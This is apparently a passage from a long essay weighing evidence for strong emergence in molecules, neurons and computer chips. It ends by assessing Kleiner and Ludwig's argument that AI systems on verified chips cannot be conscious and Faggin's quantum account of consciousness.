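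That complaint overlooks the second half of the procedure. As *What does the Born-Oppenheimer approximation mean for emergence?* (2026) explains, chemists fix the nuclei only while they calculate the electrons' energy. They then use that energy to find a wave function for the nuclei, which spreads them out as the uncertainty principle requires. Chemists can also calculate the corrections to the approximation, which are typically about √(electron mass / nuclear mass), or roughly 2 per cent for hydrogen and 0.7 per cent for carbon.

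Until recently, Hendry could also say that nobody knew how to derive a molecule's shape without treating its nuclei as fixed. *Uncertainty Estimates for Theoretical Atomic and Molecular Data* (2016) warns that without this approximation, only "a murky quantum soup" of particles would remain. *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) reports that there was still no rigorous and practical definition of molecular structure without it.

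In 2024, Lucas Lang and colleagues published a way to derive a molecule's structure from quantum theory. *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory* (2026) describes the method. The team calculated a molecule's full wave function, treating nuclei and electrons alike, and used it to find the most probable arrangement of the nuclei, which defines the structure. They tested this on three nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that share two electrons. The nuclei formed a triangle, as they do in experiments, although the team had not put that shape into the equation.

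Adamowicz, Kvaal and colleagues did the same for motion in *Laser-induced dynamic alignment of the HD molecule without the Born-Oppenheimer approximation* (2022). They simulated a molecule of one ordinary and one heavy hydrogen atom in very short laser pulses. The molecule lined up with the light, although the simulation had no built-in axis. Scerri, a philosopher of chemistry, pointed out in 2025 that calculations without the approximation are now an entire subfield.

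Three identical nuclei have no isomers, so this work doesn't yet address Hendry's best example. Ethanol has nine nuclei and 26 electrons, far too many for the same method. But Hendry argued that the Schrödinger equation could not yield a shape even in principle, and it has now yielded one. He also doesn't identify any molecule whose measured behaviour departs from the equation, as it would if a new causal power were acting.

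### How closely the numbers agree

If the laws tested on small systems failed in molecules, calculated and measured energies would differ. The two agree most closely for the smallest molecules. In 2019 Mariusz Puchalski and colleagues calculated the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart, about 4.48 eV, and Maximilian Beyer and colleagues measured it. The two values agree to better than one part in a billion.

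| What chemists calculate | Typical gap from measurement |
|---|---|
| Energy to split a hydrogen molecule | 0.000000003 eV |
| Vibrations and rotations of water | 0.0001 eV |
| Energy to break a molecule of a few atoms into separate atoms | 0.01 eV |
| Strength with which a drug binds to a protein | 0.04 eV or more |

The gap grows because the calculations become harder. For proteins, chemists usually replace the Schrödinger equation with simplified forces that they have partly fitted to experiments. These results don't suggest that the law fails in larger molecules, but the evidence that it holds becomes weaker. A new influence of 0.01 eV would be undetectable in a protein, although it would be obvious in hydrogen. An ion channel is a protein with thousands of atoms, and 0.01 eV is more than a third of the energy of thermal motion at body temperature.

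### From patches of membrane to nerve impulses

Physiologists can avoid this difficulty by measuring what the parts of a nerve cell do and using the measurements to predict, without quantum mechanics, what the whole cell will do.

Hodgkin and Huxley did this with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. They used electronics to hold the voltage across the membrane at a series of fixed values, so that no impulse could occur, and recorded how much sodium and potassium current flowed at each. They then wrote down how the voltage should change when nothing holds it:

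C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the current that arrives from elsewhere. The other terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each *g* is the largest conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The quantities *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the channels have opened or shut. They vary between 0 and 1, at rates that depend on the voltage.

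Huxley solved the equations on a hand-cranked calculator. The solution was an impulse of about the right size and shape. It started only above a threshold, and for a brief period afterwards the fibre could hardly fire again. The predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the measured 21.2.

This is good evidence that the separate patches of membrane together produce an impulse. But Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the rates of opening and closing to their data rather than deriving them from the laws of atoms. They warned against taking the agreement as proof of any particular mechanism.

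In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann found that the smooth currents consist of small steps, which occur at random as single channels open. They pressed the tip of a fine glass pipette against a frog's muscle fibre and saw the current jump by a few trillionths of an ampere each time a channel opened. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Neher recorded from single sodium channels in cultured rat muscle cells. The average of many recordings rose and fell in the same way as the current through a whole cell.

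Whole neurons can also respond very consistently. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into cells in slices of rat cortex, and the cells fired at the same moments each time, to within about a millisecond. This leaves little room for an extra influence on a neuron in a slice. But as far as anyone knows, neither a slice nor a squid's fibre in a dish is conscious.

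### How much of the brain is still unknown

In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff says that he once accepted the argument that scientists would have found strong emergence by now if it existed, but changed his mind after talking to neuroscientists. They know the basic chemistry of nerve cells very well and the large-scale functions of the brain fairly well, but very little about how the cells carry out those functions. New causal principles could therefore begin to operate between these two levels, and Goff doesn't find it credible that anyone knows enough to rule this out.

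As evidence, he says that each pixel of a typical brain scan covers 5.5 million neurons. He adds that researchers had finished only 70 per cent of the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a maggot's brain, which has 10,000 neurons compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

The first two figures are out of date. A scanner that David Feinberg and colleagues described in 2023 can record activity in cubes about 0.4 millimetres across, which would contain about 6,000 neurons at the density Goff's figure implies. That year, Michael Winding and colleagues also published the complete connectome of a fruit fly larva's brain, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. A large collaboration finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025.

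Goff could fairly answer that a human brain still has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's. A wiring diagram also shows which cells touch, but not whether anything besides electrochemistry moves the ions inside them. To test that, researchers have to use the diagram to predict what the animal's cells will do.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated nearly the whole adult fly brain with extremely simple neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. All the simulated neurons had the same properties, and the team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond, including those that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct. In 2026, the company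 Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated fly body, although separate controllers worked out the details of its movements.

This result is better evidence against emergent powers than a more lifelike simulation tuned to match a living brain would be. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the same animal watched videos. Its researchers also trained artificial neural networks on such recordings, and the networks predicted responses to new videos well. But a network trained on recordings from a conscious brain would also learn the effects of any emergent power. Shiu's team based their predictions on the parts and the wiring, so an emergent power that strongly affected feeding could have made those predictions wrong.

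However, their test only showed which neurons respond, and could easily have missed an influence that changed a cell's firing by a few per cent. Nobody knows whether flies are conscious, either. Simulations of mammal brains are much larger but harder to check. In November 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute ran a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. This showed that computers can handle a model of that size, but did not test whether the model does what a particular mouse's cortex does.

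### From synapses to the whole nervous system

Papineau's argument from physiology relies largely on detailed knowledge of cells. In *Causal Closure, Synaptic Transmission and Emergent Mental Properties*, the philosopher Giacomo Zanotti (2023) explains why such knowledge is not enough to rule out emergent powers. He grants for the sake of argument that every event at a synapse has a sufficient physical cause. But emergent powers might act only at a higher level of organisation than the single synapse.

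Zanotti says a physicalist has to assume additivity to close the gap. Additivity is the principle that things acting together produce the sum of what each would produce alone, once we take their arrangement into account. A watch satisfies it because only the gears and their arrangement contribute to telling the time, even though no single gear can tell it alone.

Emergentists deny something close to additivity. Establishing additivity for the nervous system would refute strong emergence directly, and physicalists would hardly need the argument from completeness. Zanotti describes how researchers might do it. They would find out what each working part does and which laws govern the parts' interactions, then check whether the behaviour follows. He thinks this is out of reach for now. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has complained that researchers still lack a complete working model of even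 the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a known wiring diagram.

The worm is weak evidence for emergence. Its wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each synapse or the effects of the chemicals that drift between cells, so a model could fail for many ordinary reasons. Zanotti's logic is right, but he slightly understates the evidence. Hodgkin and Huxley predicted a whole impulse from patches of membrane, and Shiu's team predicted a feeding response from single cells. These were modest tests of additivity, and it held in both. Beyond these tests, Carroll relies on locality, which implies additivity for particles and fields everywhere. His argument works only for someone who already accepts that locality holds in brains.

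### What the evidence could miss

Ion channels are a natural place to look when estimating how large an emergent influence could be without anyone having noticed it, because a small push on one channel can start a much larger flow of ions.

A typical voltage-sensitive channel opens when parts of the protein that carry about 12 elementary charges move across the membrane. If the voltage changes by 50 millivolts, the energy involved is

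12 × 0.05 V = 0.6 eV ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

A calorimeter accurate to one part in a thousand could miss about 0.1 watts from a resting person. That would be enough for

0.1 ÷ (9.6 × 10⁻²⁰) ≈ 10¹⁸ channel openings per second

For comparison, an impulse lets very roughly a billion sodium ions into a nerve cell, and a channel passes several thousand each time it opens, so each impulse takes between 100,000 and 200,000 openings. If all 86 billion neurons fired once a second, the brain would need about 10¹⁶ openings a second. A mind could therefore supply a hundred times the energy needed for all of them without the calorimeter detecting it. The mind would not have to supply energy for the flow of ions that follows, because the cell has already stored that energy by pumping the ions across its membrane.

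Electrical recordings are far more sensitive, but they have a blind spot too. When a channel is nearly always shut, a small change in voltage multiplies its odds of opening by e^(qV/kT), where *q* is the charge that moves and *kT*, the thermal energy, is about 0.027 eV at body temperature. For one millivolt and 12 charges,

e^(0.012/0.027) ≈ 1.6

An error of one millivolt thus changes the odds by about 60 per cent. Physiologists often don't know the voltage across a membrane to much better than a millivolt. If a special force had the same effect as an extra millivolt, a researcher who compared the channel's behaviour with a prediction would probably blame the mismatch on the equipment.

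So existing evidence would show if a mind regularly made cells fire without any input, and quite possibly if it doubled their firing rates. But if a mind only shifted the odds of millions of channels opening by a few per cent, the effect would easily go unnoticed.

### A better experiment

Hardly anyone has looked for such a shift. *How Neuroscience Supports Interactive Dualism* found no neurophysiology research that directly investigates whether a non-physical mind acts on the brain. A good experiment would compare the same parts inside and outside a conscious brain, using predictions based on the parts alone.

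One version would use a single type of channel:

1. Researchers choose a channel whose opening depends on voltage and on little else, and measure it in isolated patches of membrane.
2. They seal a pipette onto a living cell in a mouse's cortex, so that electronics control the voltage across one small patch.
3. They record from the patch while the mouse is awake, in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic, and measure the temperature and calcium level beside it.
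4. They publish the opening probability they expect in each state before they analyse the data.
5. The people who count the openings don't know which recording came from which state.

Detecting a rise in probability from 0.30 to 0.31 takes about 33,000 independent observations in each state, as it does for the synapses in the test of Eccles's theory. If the channel provides 100 observations a second, that is five and a half minutes of recording per state. This rise corresponds to an energy of about 0.0013 eV, less than 1/400 of the energy that opens the channel.

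Keeping everything else constant would be much harder than collecting the data. A voltage change of 0.1 millivolts could produce the same shift, and so could a temperature change of about 0.4 °C if warming speeds up opening but not closing. A mouse's brain can warm by that much when the mouse wakes. The pipette would have to hold both voltage and temperature steady.

An emergentist might object that a patch under a pipette no longer takes part in the brain's conscious activity. A second version of the experiment avoids this by testing whole neurons, starting in an awake animal. Researchers would record the inputs that reach a neuron and when it fires, then remove the tissue, keep the neuron alive in a dish and give it the same inputs. Mainen and Sejnowski's results suggest that it should fire at nearly the same times. Current methods can't record every input to a neuron, so the match would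 be rough at first. But if a mind were changing when neurons fire, the errors in different neurons should correlate with what the animal was about to do, whereas errors from missing inputs should shrink as the recordings improve. Surgeons sometimes remove living cortex from people with epilepsy after recording from it, so a limited version might be possible in humans.

A null result would raise *d*, the probability that research would have detected a special force, by an amount that people could finally calculate. A positive result would be disputed for a long time. Zanotti points out that neuroscientists who find a gap in a chain of physical causes look for another physical cause, and they would be right to check temperature, calcium and drugs first. The emergentist's case would become serious if the shift remained after researchers controlled for all of these, appeared in other laboratories,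 and vanished whenever the animal lost consciousness.

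## What the argument shows about computer chips

Engineers can set a computer chip to an exact starting state, work out from its parts what it should do, and compare that prediction with what it does, bit by bit and as often as they like. This experiment is routine on a chip but would be very hard on a brain. If new powers can appear in sufficiently complex machines as well as in brains, the chips that run large AI models are an obvious place to look for them.

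Engineers also start with far more knowledge than neuroscientists have. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, describe two rounds of checks. Before manufacture, designers use simulations and formal proofs to confirm that the planned circuits will perform the specified computation. These checks rely on quantum theory, because electrons can tunnel through the thin insulating layer in a transistor, and designers must keep this leakage small. After manufacture, engineers test the physical chip against the same specification.

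### From voltage to bit

The simplest logic gate, a NOT gate, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It has two transistors, which are switches controlled by a voltage. One connects the output wire to a supply at, say, 1 volt, and the other connects it to ground at 0 volts. A low input turns the first switch on and the second off, so the output rises to 1 volt. A high input does the reverse.

Suppose the input should be 0 volts, but activity in a neighbouring wire has pushed it up to 0.15. A typical transistor needs about 0.3 volts before it conducts much, so the switch to ground stays almost off. The output settles within about 0.01 volts of 1 volt, because it draws its voltage from the supply and not from the noisy input. The next gate removes most of the remaining error. A clock also removes small timing errors, because storage circuits copy a voltage only at each tick, after the gates have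 settled. Many memories store extra bits that let the hardware find and correct a wrong one.

Heat makes the voltage on a wire fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is the wire's capacity to store charge. For a wire with a capacity of 10⁻¹⁵ farads in a warm chip, this is

√(4.8 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 0.002 volts

A change of one millivolt can raise the odds that an ion channel opens by 60 per cent, so a brain could amplify a tiny mental influence. A logic gate would erase such an influence, because its margin of 0.3 volts is 300 times larger than that change.

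Correct output is poor evidence against very weak forces inside a chip. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) points out that infinitely many physical states count as the same bit, and a force could shift a wire from one to another without anyone noticing. But a force that never changed a bit would never change what the computer did, so correct output is still very good evidence against an influence on the machine's behaviour.

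### Errors and their causes

Chips sometimes depart from their specifications, for example when radiation flips a stored bit. Near the ground, the main radiation hazard is neutrons from cosmic rays. A neutron that hits an atom in the chip produces charged fragments, which can release enough charge to flip the bit.

*Trikarenos* (2024) describes a test in which researchers placed a processor with about 2.56 million bits of memory in a neutron beam. They counted 18,786 memory errors, which works out at a probability of 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ that a given bit flips for each neutron per square centimetre. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) puts the natural rate in New York at about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. The processor's expected error rate there is

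13 × 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 2.56 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about one error every 320 years. Large data centres have so much memory that they see such errors regularly.

The cause of a particular error is harder to identify outside a beam. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) compared two years of memory errors on a Barcelona supercomputer with records of neutron levels. The hardware had corrected 4.5 million errors and failed to correct 71, and the study found no sign that either number depended on cosmic rays. Engineers who blame radiation for an unexplained flip may be guessing. The usual alternative explanation is defective memory cells.

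Manufacturing faults are a larger problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed. About 1,000 of those chips silently produce wrong results. Among AI chips that Google already knew to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days.

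Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their makers for detailed study, and the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of those they received. Other records have gaps too. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that the manufacturer's manual gave no detailed description of the most common error on one supercomputer's newest graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

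If a mind arising from an AI model's computation caused some of the unexplained errors, those errors should follow the model from one machine to another, whereas hardware faults stay with the machine. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified 678 unexpected interruptions while Meta trained a language model on about 32,000 GPUs. Only seven had no known cause. Silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, all of which the team traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

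Faults also leave patterns that reflect a chip's construction. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in which part of a GPU's circuitry was stuck at 0 or 1. The wrong results appeared at regular intervals in memory, matching how a GPU divides work among its circuits.

Companies now look for such faults during training. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes repeating any training step with suspicious results and comparing the intermediate values from each chip. Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar comparisons between copies of a model, which exposed software bugs as well as defective GPUs.

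These comparisons would miss an emergent power that acted the same way every time, because every copy would deviate identically. To detect it, engineers would need to save the inputs to one small step inside a running model, repeat that step alone on another machine, and compare the bits. Programmers already do something close to this when they debug arithmetic routines. A mismatch that appeared on every machine running the model and had no cause in the software would be remarkable, and none is known.

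### Why a language model gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program then usually picks one at random, but users can switch this off and have it always take the most probable token. The same prompt should then always give the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies, which might look like spontaneity.

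In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to arithmetic. They gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

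Computers store most of the numbers in a model with only a few significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding loses the 0.1 when the computer adds it to a huge number. Thinking Machines found that the order of the additions varied with the number of requests the server handled together, because a busy server divides up its sums differently from a quiet one. When the server received exactly the same set of requests, the model's calculations came out the same. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a GPU's parallel circuits finish their work at unpredictable times. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

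The team rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrived, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from a second group, LMSYS, reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with ordinary routines, but only one in each test with the fixed order.

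### Kleiner and Ludwig's argument

Kleiner and Ludwig use the reliability of chips to argue that AI systems are not conscious. They assume that consciousness is "dynamically relevant", which means that a conscious system changes over time differently from how a theory without consciousness says it should:

S is conscious ⇒ k_M ≠ k_R

Here k_R is the development of system S according to a theory that leaves consciousness out, such as quantum theory, and k_M is its development according to the true theory of consciousness. Their proof works by contradiction:

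1. Suppose an AI system on a verified chip is conscious.
2. Because of the verification, its computation is exactly what quantum theory alone predicts.
3. Whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, so a system that developed exactly as quantum theory predicts would also be conscious.
4. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system develops exactly as quantum theory predicts.
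5. So the AI system is not conscious.

The second step relies too heavily on verification. Nobody can test a chip on every input, since a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Engineers also do most of their testing before anyone runs a large model on the chips. If new powers appeared only in a large running model, those tests would neither reveal nor prevent them. Evidence from machines in use is more relevant, and it supports the premise. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that verification is imperfect but expect the effects of consciousness to be systematic and the remaining faults to be mostly random. The faults in Meta's servers were not random, since a few machines kept causing them, but they depended on the hardware rather than the model.

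The logic gate leaves open the possibility that consciousness moves some electrons in a chip without changing any bits. The system would then depart from quantum theory while its computation stayed the same. In the third step, Kleiner and Ludwig exclude this possibility by defining AI consciousness as a matter of computation alone, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on the physical hardware can reject that definition. Even so, a consciousness that changed no bits would have no effect on anything the machine said.

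The argument covers most of today's AI systems, because they run on ordinary digital chips. Kleiner and Ludwig leave open whether it also covers quantum computers, because consciousness might affect how a quantum state collapses. They also consider chips that compute with real randomness, where consciousness could affect which outcome occurs but could not change the probabilities without violating the chip's specification.

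The assumption of dynamical relevance matters most. In an earlier version of *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) called the reason for accepting it "very good, if not compelling". Their reason is that scientists study consciousness through people's reports and brain activity, which would provide no evidence about consciousness if they did not depend on it. In the published version, Kleiner and Ludwig repeat this point more cautiously and say that they do not establish the assumption.

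Weak emergence can explain, without any departure from physics, why reports depend on consciousness. The pressure of a gas pushes a piston, although every molecule obeys the usual laws. If the pressure were different, the piston would move differently, because the molecules would be moving differently. In the same way, a person who was not in pain would not report pain, because their brain would be in a different physical state. Kleiner and Ludwig say their definition doesn't cover cases in which consciousness is simply grounded in a physical state.

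They do suggest that some forms of weak emergence imply dynamical relevance. For example, consciousness might be a cognitive function that makes a brain behave differently from what a neuroscience without that function would predict. They prove that any behavior that departs from a higher-level theory in this way also departs from quantum theory. But the proof assumes that the two theories make the same predictions about how the system develops. That assumption fails if consciousness is weakly emergent, because quantum theory already covers its effects, while the neuroscience predicts the wrong behavior because it omits the function. Similarly, adding a spell-checker to a word processor changes how the program behaves without requiring any transistor to violate its specification.

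Kleiner and Ludwig also conclude that if an AI system says it is conscious, its consciousness cannot be the reason it says so. This follows from their theorem unless the system's consciousness is weakly emergent. In that case, the state that produced the words could be conscious, although the words alone would not prove it.

### Must a conscious system be quantum?

Federico Faggin, who designed the first commercial microprocessor, also denies that ordinary chips can be conscious. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says engineers have a "perfect understanding" of the microprocessor and calls it "a wholly deterministic system". He developed his alternative with the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano.

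In *Hard Problem and Free Will*, D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) propose that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. They argue that nobody can share another person's experience, even in principle. Anyone can read classical information, such as the bits in a computer, without disturbing it, so they can copy it. But nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. D'Ariano and Faggin conclude that the information in experience must be quantum. They add that a conscious system must be in a pure state, a quantum state that is fully definite in itself, and they identify free will with the unpredictable outcomes of quantum processes.

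The privacy of experience is weak evidence that experience is quantum information. Someone who copied all the information in a brain would not have that brain's experiences, just as someone who reads a complete description of a toothache doesn't feel the pain. If the copy were conscious, it would have experiences of its own. Experience could therefore be private even if the information behind it were easy to copy.

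The theory also has trouble explaining how brains qualify, because decoherence threatens large pure states in brains just as it threatens the superpositions in Orch OR. Ruling out chips because their bits are classical would not solve this problem.

The theory's predictions are also unclear. D'Ariano and Faggin say that their principles do not interfere with physical laws, but in the interview Faggin says that the brain "diverges" from scientists' predictions when consciousness intervenes. If the outcomes follow the Born rule, no statistical test would show a divergence. Faggin's statements about machines are in similar tension. According to Closer to Truth's *Faggin's Quantum Information-Based Panpsychism*, he predicts that no machine can ever have consciousness, but in the interview he says that a fleeting consciousness accompanies a quantum computer's pure state, but that the device itself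 experiences nothing.

### Consciousness without new powers

The evidence from chips counts against new causal powers in chips, but not against consciousness in them. If consciousness is weakly emergent, a suitably organised program could be conscious while every gate followed its specification, just as gliders appear when a computer runs the Game of Life. Epiphenomenalists and Russellian monists can also accept conscious chips that never deviate from their specifications. None of this shows that any existing AI system is conscious, because a perfectly reliable chip might still lack the organisation or material required for consciousness.

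Whether the reliability of chips is evidence that they aren't conscious depends on whether brains also follow the known laws of physics. If experimenters found that consciousness moved ions in brains in ways the Core Theory doesn't predict, the absence of similar effects in chips would be a good reason to doubt that chips were conscious. But if brains follow the known laws as closely as chips do, following them cannot be what makes a chip unconscious.
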